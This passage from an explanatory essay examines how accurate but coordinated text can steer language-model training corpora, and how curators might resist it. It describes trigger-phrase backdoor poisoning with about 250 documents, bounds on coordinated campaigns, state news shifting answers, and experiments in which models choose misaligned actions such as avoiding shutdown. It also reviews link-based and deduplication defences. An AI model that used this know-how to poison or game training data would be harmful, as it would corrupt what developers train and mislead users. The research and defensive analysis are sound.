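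The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A shift of only 2 or 3 points might count as "measurable". Zhang and colleagues also wrote all their planted text as conversations with an assistant, the same format they later used to test the models, so essays would probably have had less effect. And 0.1% of a three-trillion-token corpus like Dolma is a lot of text, equal to three million essays of a thousand tokens each.

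### Why 250 documents are enough for a trigger

The much smaller figure of 250 documents for planting a hidden trigger comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were mostly trained on more ordinary text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, each containing a passage of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

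The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Larger models trained on more clean text, but this did not weaken the attack.

It doesn't follow that 250 essays could turn a model against dams. The trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so adding clean text doesn't change the model's evidence about what comes after it. But a bigger corpus includes more of what people have written about dams.

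A campaign would have to grow with the corpus to keep its share of the text on a subject. Suppose one token in every 100,000 on the web is about removing dams, and a campaign adds 420,000 tokens on the subject, about as many as the 250 documents contained. A corpus of 6 billion tokens, the smallest in the main experiment, would have 60,000 other tokens on the subject, so the campaign's would make up 88% of the total. Its share would be 14% in the 260-billion-token corpus and 0.7% in a corpus of 6 trillion tokens.

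The result carries over better to subjects that hardly anyone writes about. The engineer's own dam might be named on a dozen pages. If her friends published 250 different accurate pages about it and the curators kept them, the model would probably learn most of what it knew about the dam from those pages. The Citroen experiment may fall between the two cases, because the brands are well known but few pages compare them directly.

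Souly and colleagues note that they didn't test whether the trigger survives the fine-tuning that real chatbots go through, or whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. In a second experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

### What a coordinated group can guarantee

There is a theory of how competing text limits a campaign. Hardt, one of the people behind *Strategic Classification*, published it in 2023 with Eric Mazumdar, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Tijana Zrnic under the name algorithmic collective action. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains, a fraction α of the people who supply a firm's data agree to change what they supply, and the firm then learns from the mixture:

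data the firm sees = α × (the group's data) + (1 − α) × (everyone else's data)

In one of the strategies, the group plants a signal. Its members put a chosen feature into their data and always pair it with the answer they want. For the engineer's friends, the feature could be a particular question about old dams and the answer could be "remove it". The group's success, S, is the chance that the firm's model gives the wanted answer when somebody uses the signal. If the firm learns the mixture perfectly and always gives the most common answer, then

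S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × Δ × ξ

Here ξ is the share of everyone else's data that already has the signal. Δ is the share of that data that gives the most common answer minus the share that gives the wanted answer. If 90% of the existing pages say to keep the dam and 10% give the wanted answer, to remove it, Δ is 0.8.

The group can lose on a wording of the question only if its own text for that wording doesn't outweigh the rival answer's lead in everyone else's text. Added up over all wordings, that lead is at most (1 − α) × Δ × ξ, so the group's text on losing wordings can't total more than that. Dividing this limit by α, the size of the group's text, gives the bound on the chance of failure.

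For a corpus made of documents of equal weight, the formula simplifies. If C is the number of documents the group contributes and M is the number of other documents with the signal, the bound becomes

S ≥ 1 − Δ × (M ÷ C)

The guarantee depends on corpus size only through M, which is usually larger for a larger corpus. The guarantee for Δ = 0.8 is as follows.

| Other documents with the signal (M) | The group's documents (C) | Guaranteed success |
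|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 100% |
| 300 | 3,000 | 92% |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 20% |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | None |

The first row is the trigger phrase and the last is a well-covered public dispute, for which the group would need more than 24,000 documents before the bound guaranteed anything.

The bound overstates what the group in the first row can achieve. A perfect learner would pick up a unique phrase from one document, but Souly and colleagues' models didn't learn theirs from 100 documents. The full version of the theorem subtracts more for a firm that learns imperfectly. In the other rows, the bound may understate what the group can achieve, because it gives only the minimum the group is sure of, and real models also apply what they learn from one question to similar ones.

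The theory was built for groups whose members supply the data directly, such as musicians trying to get more exposure on a streaming service or drivers trying to raise fares on a ride-hailing platform. Members of a campaign to influence a corpus supply web pages, and C includes only the pages that survive the crawl and curation. If a third of them survive, the group has to write three times as many as it would if they all did.

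Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) derives guarantees that a group can calculate itself. It also adds another aim, unplanting, which is to stop the model from linking a signal with a certain answer. A dam's owners might use it to stop a model from linking old dams with danger. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) covers several groups acting at once, as would be usual in a real dispute.

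Getting enough people to take part is a separate problem. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) connects the theory to older social science on free-riding. Every river charity gains if the others write good pages about dams, so each has a reason to leave the work to them. A ministry doesn't have this problem because it can pay its staff to write.

### State news in a model that knew little Chinese

Waight and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to choosing among genuine documents. They took Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three collections of 41,517 Chinese documents:

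- newspaper articles that followed government scripts
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the first group by broad topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, with anything resembling state-coordinated media removed

The researchers saved each model at ten points during the extra pretraining, up to 64,000 training examples, and gave every saved version the same short instruction tuning, mostly in English. They then asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a version without the extra pretraining.

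After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new model's answer was the one more favourable to China almost 80% of the time. If the extra text had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. The other two collections also pushed the answers in China's favour, but by less. The figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so it can't be compared directly with Graf and colleagues' points.

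When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on general web pages both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

Both kinds of news came from state-controlled papers, in the same years and on broadly the same topics, so the gap in the model's answers comes from which articles it read. Anyone who could swap one set for the other in a corpus would change the answers without writing any new text. However, the researchers didn't check either set for accuracy, and the topic categories were broad (local politics, for example), so the two sets may have covered different events.

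A referee for *Nature*, which published the paper, objected that this is nothing like how companies train models. In a real corpus, state news is a small part of the Chinese text and sits among neutral and critical pages, while this small model's extra training used almost nothing else. The objection is fair, and Waight and colleagues add that models tend to be influenced most by the text they are trained on last, which here was the state news. The experiment shows the direction in which such text pushes a model, but the model's exposure to it was far greater than any campaign could arrange.

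When the researchers translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese, the scripted news had a smaller effect. They got results similar to the main experiment's with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share written characters with simplified Chinese. It was largest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean.

### What commercial models answer

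Outsiders can't retrain commercial models without the state news, so Waight and colleagues asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and in English, expecting each answer to draw more on text in the language of the question. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's paired answers, which had been translated into a single language so that they couldn't tell which was which. They picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would give.

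The researchers then used language models as judges to test more systems. The answer to the Chinese question was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions that real people had typed into a chatbot or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Those audits covered models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers have since repeated them on current models, and every model they tried still answers questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, despite two years of better models and more safety work.

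The same difference between languages appears elsewhere. Waight and colleagues picked 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models' answers were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Where it was freest, there was little difference, or the local answers were slightly more critical. A repeat with newer models covered 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation.

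The audits can't isolate the cause of the gap. People writing freely in Chinese may think better of China than people writing in English do. The gap could also come from censorship of critical pages rather than from the state's own articles, or from companies fine-tuning their models less thoroughly in some languages than in others. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, and they base their argument on all six together.

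Their study of vaccine schedules is a better guide to the effect of truthful text. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in 56 languages, at what age a child should get each dose. When a country's official timing differed from the American one, the models gave the American answer between 51% and 69% of the time. GPT-4o gave the country's own timing in an estimated 8% of cases when the country had 60% of its language's speakers, and in an estimated 16.8% when it had 98%.

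Having a language nearly to itself roughly doubled a health ministry's influence on the model, but the model was still wrong about five times in six. American schedules are all over the web, and many other countries follow the same timing. The model mostly followed this more common text, which was wrong for the country in question, instead of accurate text that an official source repeated consistently. It might reproduce the engineer's flow figures more reliably, since nobody is publishing conflicting figures for her river.

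### Adding and removing text about AI

Most of these experiments added text, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) also removed some in *Alignment Pretraining*. They tested whether the web's many stories about machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off make models behave worse. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens, on 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. One action was aligned, meaning in line with what the AI's developers intended, and the other served the AI's own interests, for instance by avoiding shutdown.

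Some scenarios are based on articles and others on textbooks. The generated training documents cover situations similar to those in the article-based scenarios. None were generated for the textbook-based scenarios, so these test whether the effect spreads beyond what the added text covered.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
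| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The model in the second row differs only in which existing pages it was trained on. The researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove 9.3% of the pretraining text, then filled the gap with more of the remaining pages. The resulting model chose the misaligned action 14 points less often. But the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, both favourable and unfavourable. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if a curator kept the subject and changed only the balance between them, as someone steering a corpus would try to do.

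Adding good examples worked better than removing the subject, even though the added documents contained only about a ninth as much text as the existing pages about AI. A likely reason is that most pages about AI never describe a machine facing this kind of choice, so they hardly compete with documents that do. In the theory above, M counts only the pages that bear on the exact question, so it can be small even when the subject is popular. By the same reasoning, a campaign would do better to address a narrow question that few pages answer, such as what happens to a town's water supply after an old dam is removed, than to add another essay on whether dams are good.

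The added text was machine-written, and much of it was made up. The researchers already had the article scenarios when they produced it, and they made about 2,800 documents for each one. This makes it poor evidence about genuine pages, although the textbook result shows that the effect wasn't limited to the situations covered. The effect was also lopsided, since text about badly behaved AIs raised misaligned choices by only 6 points on the article scenarios and not at all on the others, perhaps because the web already has plenty of such text.

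In this case the effect survived fine-tuning. With a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary web text. The model pretrained on the bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, so pretraining examples don't always push the finished model toward the behavior they show.

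Tice and colleagues could change the corpus far more easily than any outsider could. Their added text made up 1% of the corpus, ten times Graf and colleagues' highest dose, and it didn't have to get past a crawler or a quality filter. They also found that adding the text only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and only a developer can choose when a model trains on a given text. To match their dose, an outsider would have to get about 7.5 million documents into their corpus of 550 billion tokens, which is about a fifth the size of Dolma.

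## What can curators do about it, and at what cost?

A campaign for removing old dams could make a corpus lopsided even if a fact-checker read every page and found no errors. To limit steering that uses only true statements, a curator has to check whether the pages come from one actor, how much of the text on a subject comes from one source, and how the text got into the crawl. None of these factors makes a page bad in itself. For example, a national dam inspectorate probably writes much of the web's text about dams, as it should.

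### Where publicity ends

Curators need some idea of which conduct they object to. They count votes, links and stars because each is supposed to be somebody's independent judgement of a page. Publicity gives people a reason to make that judgement, while manipulation fakes it. If the engineer asks the river charity to link to her essay, the charity can read the essay and refuse, so a link from it still reflects its independent judgement. A link she pays for doesn't reflect independent judgement, and neither do votes she casts from ten accounts of her own.

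By this standard, the Burke Institute was manipulating when it put a false author's name on a genuine article. The same is true of a ministry that runs four hundred sites as if they were unrelated, or a programmer who buys stars. A ministry that publishes the same articles under its own name is doing publicity, no matter how much it spends.

Some cases fall in between. The Hanover Institute told its readers who was paying, but in a footer that text extraction may discard. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) also noted, in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, that it is generally hard to tell whether a group of sites link to one another because they are usefully related or to raise their rank.

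The opposing view is that only the resulting mixture of text matters. A model learns only from the text, so 300 pages written by volunteers affect it as much as 300 identical pages written by a ministry's hidden contractors. Two fake upvotes might add one page to a corpus, while a well-funded press office working openly could add thousands.

This argument is right about the effect on the model, but the curator still has to decide what the mixture should be. Support for removing dams probably differs among web pages, the public and engineers, and choosing one of those shares as the target means taking a position in the dispute. A rule about conduct avoids that choice but can't restrain a rich actor who hides nothing. Limits on how much any one owner can contribute partly address both concerns, because they apply to every side.

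### Limits on each owner

Suppose 1,000 pages about old dams survive curation, with no more than ten from any one owner, and 100 of them are in favour of removing the dams. A ministry that favours removal then publishes 300 accurate pages, ten on each of 30 domains, and all of them survive.

| Rule | Pages for removal | Other pages | Share for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ministry publishes | 100 | 900 | 10% |
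| No limit | 400 | 900 | 31% |
| Ten pages per domain | 400 | 900 | 31% |
| Ten pages per owner | 110 | 900 | 11% |

The limit per domain does nothing, because the ministry has spread its pages across domains. The limit per owner removes almost all of the gain, but it does less on obscure subjects. If the web had only a dozen pages about the engineer's own dam, ten more from one owner would make up 45% of the total.

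A limit can also distort the mixture. If the inspectorate had written 80 of the 900 other pages, the limit would cut 70 of them, and the share for removal would rise to 12%. The corpus would also lose most of the pages from what is probably the best-informed source on the subject.

Thirty independent charities with ten pages each would all get in under the limit, and the share would be 31% again. That counts as publicity by the earlier standard, so curators have no reason to stop it.

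The hard part is finding out which sites have the same owner. Curators would have to infer this from shared servers, matching page designs or dense links between sites, but these often occur among unrelated sites too. For example, thousands of forums look alike because they run the same software. A blogging platform has one owner but millions of authors, so it would need an exception, and a campaign could use that exception too.

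Removing near-copies stops only the simplest campaigns. Graf and colleagues added a deduplication step to their simulation, but it did not change how many planted comments survived, because the step compared whole documents and each comment was on a different page. State-coordinated text also remained common in the Chinese corpus after deduplication.

Deduplication also misses pages that make the same points in different words, which language models can now produce easily. A curator could instead compare pages by meaning, using an embedding model. But articles from five newspapers that each sent a reporter to the same public hearing would then look like duplicates, and the corpus would lose the independent confirmation.

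### Spreading trust from vetted sites

Search engines faced a similar problem with link farms. Gyöngyi and colleagues' answer, TrustRank, starts from sites that a person has checked and spreads trust along their links. It relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. The formula is PageRank with one term changed:

T(x) = (1 − α) × d(x) + α × sum, over every site y that links to x, of T(y) ÷ L(y)

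L(y) and α are the same as in PageRank. PageRank sets d(x) equal for all sites, but here it is 1/178 for each of 178 vetted sites and zero for all others. A thousand new domains that link to one another have no trust to pass on, so they can't raise a target's score.

To find the 178 sites, the researchers ranked sites by how easily the rest of the web could be reached from them, dropped those missing from the major web directories, and examined the top 1,250 by hand. They kept only sites run by a clearly identifiable authority, such as a government body, a university or a company.

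They tested the method on 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista. One of the researchers judged a sample of 1,000 sites. Of the 748 that were usable, 135 were spam. The team split the sites into 20 groups by PageRank, and again into 20 groups of the same sizes by TrustRank. Almost 20% of the judged sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the top five TrustRank groups had virtually none.

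More than 13 million sites, over a third of the total, received no trust because they had no incoming links. The researchers didn't think this mattered much, since a search engine would rank those sites low anyway, but a corpus that left them out would lose whatever good text they held. *Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 follow-up, found that the method also favours larger communities that are better represented among the vetted sites.

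TrustRank would help little against truthful steering by a state. A ministry's official site is the kind of site the researchers chose to vet, so the ministry could start with trust and pass it to its other sites through links. The engineer would have to wait for a trusted site to link to her work.

### Removing links from known sellers

Anti-TrustRank starts from known spam sites and runs TrustRank's calculation backwards along the links, so a site scores badly if it links to spam or to other sites that do.

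Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions*, used this method to reduce the reach of unreliable news sites without penalising those sites directly. They worked with 3,211 news sites, 2,090 of them rated reliable, mostly by Media Bias/Fact Check. They targeted link schemes, which are sites that place on the order of 100,000 links to raise another site's rank.

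They began with a small graph of the ten sites that linked most often to each news site. To find link schemes, they looked for sites that linked heavily to at least two unreliable outlets from a random fifth of the list. They then used a statistical model to predict how much search traffic each news site would get without those links. They also tried giving less weight to links that a site repeats on many pages, for example in a sidebar.

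They next used Common Crawl's graph of 93.9 million domains and 1.6 billion links, where they could compute PageRank directly. They extended their list of link schemes with anti-TrustRank and deleted every link from the sites on it.

| Change | Unreliable news | Mixed | Reliable news |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Small graph, predicted traffic* | | | |
| Remove links from link schemes | −35% | −23% | −11% |
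| Reduce the weight of repeated links | +1% | +4% | +7% |
| Both | −32% | −20% | −5% |
| *Full graph, PageRank* | | | |
| Remove links from the extended list | −10% | −7% | −2% |
| Remove links from a stricter list | −5% | −4% | −1% |

Removing half of every site's links at random cut predicted traffic by 28% for all three groups, so the gap between groups came from which links were removed. That gap was partly a result of the study's method, because the researchers had found the link schemes by looking for sites that linked to unreliable news. The smaller effect on the full graph is the better guide because it doesn't depend on a model's predictions.

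PageRank changed by less than 5% for most domains (84.7 million), but 1.3 million lost more than 20%. The researchers looked at about 7,000 of the better-ranked domains that had lost at least half of their PageRank. Of the 3,200 or so with a known category, 293 were news and media sites, including some local papers that seemed reliable, 172 were law and government sites, and 89 were universities or colleges. Only 34 were in alternative health, gambling or sports betting, the categories where the researchers expected to find customers of link schemes.

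Carragher and colleagues suggest that link schemes also link to respectable sites as camouflage. Some of the damage may have a simpler explanation. The ten domains with the worst anti-TrustRank scores included Wikipedia, Blogspot and WordPress.com, which link to many sites of every kind. If the researchers deleted those links too, universities and government offices would have lost many genuine links.

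The stricter list in the table was meant to reduce such mistakes. It included only sites with high distrust scores for both unreliable news and scam casinos, since a business that sells links will sell them to anyone. Of the 70 worst-scoring sites, 65 were link schemes. With this list, about a million fewer domains moved by more than 5%, but the effect on unreliable news was halved.

A campaign promoting accurate pages would lose rank under this method if it bought links from the same sellers. If it built its own network and linked only to accurate pages, a search that starts from unreliable news sites would probably miss it. Common Crawl also ranks by harmonic centrality, which link farms barely affect, so deleting their links would help less there. Deleting Wikipedia's links by mistake could do more harm, because the shortest paths to many sites would become one step longer.

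### The price of resisting fake sites

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Douceur showed that nobody can rule out such attacks in practice without a central authority that vouches for identities. Cheng and Friedman later proved that no reputation score that treats all identities alike can resist them fully.

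*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that web rankings based only on links can be gamed. If a spammer builds an exact copy of the whole link graph, the ranking can't tell the copy from the original, so one of the two gets at least half of the total score, and it could be the spammer's. The proof assumes that new sites are free. Subdomains are nearly free but domains aren't, so in practice a ranking of domains is harder to cheat than the theorem suggests.

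Curators can limit a spammer's influence by basing rankings on a set of trusted sites that the spammer can't buy. Personalised PageRank models a person clicking links who, at each step, returns to the same trusted site with probability ε. Farach-Colton and colleagues define resistance as the fraction of the total cost of untrusted sites that a spammer pays, divided by the share of the total score the spammer gets. Personalised PageRank has a resistance of at least ε. At the usual ε of 0.15, a spammer who pays 1% of the total cost gets at most 1% ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7%, of the score.

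But the trusted site then receives at least 15% of the web's total score, and its neighbours also score highly. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, likewise conclude that personalised PageRank sacrifices accuracy to tolerate fake identities.

Farach-Colton and colleagues reduce this distortion by computing a separate ranking from each of several trusted sites, giving every site its lowest score across those rankings, and then rescaling. A site that scores high only because it is near one trusted site loses that advantage. With k trusted sites, the guaranteed resistance to manipulation falls by a factor of up to about 3k.

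The guarantees are weak at the scale of the web. For a graph of 118 million domains, the proof of low distortion requires ε below about 0.0002, and the guaranteed resistance is even smaller. The true trade-off may be much better than the proof guarantees, but nobody seems to have measured it on a crawl.

Newcomers also face a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick, whose work the 2026 paper summarises, found that where new names are easy to get, everyone has to distrust them. The engineer's first essay would start with as little trust as a spammer's, because both appear under new names.

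### Comments and earlier snapshots

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to curation pipelines, all aimed at planted comments. They haven't tested any of them.

They suggest that extraction software could recognise comments and either delete them or filter them separately from the article. The quality of the page would then no longer get its comments into the training data. Deleting all comments would also remove readers' corrections and the accurate flow figures from the engineer's friends. Separate filters would keep some of these, but most comments are so short that a quality classifier would have little text to assess.

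Curators could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. By Graf and colleagues' counts, these are about 23% of pages with comments, or 0.8% of crawled pages, so the corpus would lose little. But some good articles would get less weight because their publishers allow comments without an account.

The remaining proposal is to compare captures of the same page from different crawls and flag pages where new comments have appeared. Genuine readers also comment after a page is published, so the comparison would flag every lively discussion. It would work better if curators looked for the same claim appearing on many pages at once. Carragher and colleagues suggest something similar for links, which link farms probably add in bursts, and point out that researchers could study this with Common Crawl's old web graphs.

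Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating repetitive comments. They have their own reasons to do so, but a model developer can't require them to.

### Unlike signals and regular audits

Campaigns are harder to run when pages must score well on signals that respond to different things. Three classifiers built on the same embedding model don't provide that variety, since Wikipedia-style rewriting raised all three scores together. Link and text signals differ more. Gan and Suel, in *Improving Web Spam Classifiers Using Link Structure*, added link information to a spam classifier for a similar reason, though they warn that spammers respond to every new technique with one of their own.

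How a curator combines signals matters as much as which signals they choose. Su and colleagues' rule keeps each page's best result, so a campaign has to score well on only one classifier. Requiring a page to score well on all of them would be safer, but classifiers agree on so few pages that little text would remain. Combining a text score with a link score, as Badoni and colleagues did, may be a better compromise.

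Before adopting a filter, a curator can rewrite held-out pages and count how many cross its cutoff, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did.

Curators can audit the corpus after filtering. DFRLab recommends checking public archives such as Common Crawl before training, especially for smaller developers, who rely on them most and are less likely to have strict controls. An audit of the whole corpus can miss a concentrated campaign. In the Chinese corpus, state-coordinated text made up a small share overall but a much larger share of text about party meetings. Searching for known names picks up innocent publishers and misses campaigns that nobody has identified, as Brandizzi's count of "Pravda" sites showed.

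A curator could instead measure how concentrated each topic is, without naming any suspects. One standard measure is the effective number of sources:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of each owner's share)

If 1,000 pages about dams have 1,000 owners, the effective number of sources is 1,000. If one ministry adds 300 pages, that number falls to about 19. A person would then have to find out whether the large source was a ministry or an inspectorate, and whether its pages deserved that much weight. The measure depends on knowing who owns each site, so a network of sites that hid its common ownership well would still look like many sources.

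### Keeping filters secret

Developers could also stop publishing their filters. Graf and colleagues note that open projects such as Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb reveal their sources and tools, which an attacker could use to prepare text that passes. They add that nobody has yet measured how much this information helps attackers. Withholding it would also keep it from people with honest aims, such as the engineer's friends.

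Secrecy harms outsiders such as researchers and small developers. Carragher and colleagues call the opacity of search engines arguably the biggest limitation of their field, because researchers can't test a defence on a ranking they can't see and have to use stand-ins such as PageRank. They suggest that search companies could give researchers access, as Meta has done for studies of its platforms. If corpora were secret, outsiders could no longer check whether a filter favours wealthy areas or gives high scores to exam questions, and small developers could no longer build on them.

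A developer could instead publish the method but withhold the current cutoffs and list of vetted sites until training is over. A campaign would then have to prepare its pages using the previous corpus's settings. This would work only if the settings changed substantially between corpora, and it wouldn't protect against changes that raise a page's score under almost any filter, such as clearer writing.
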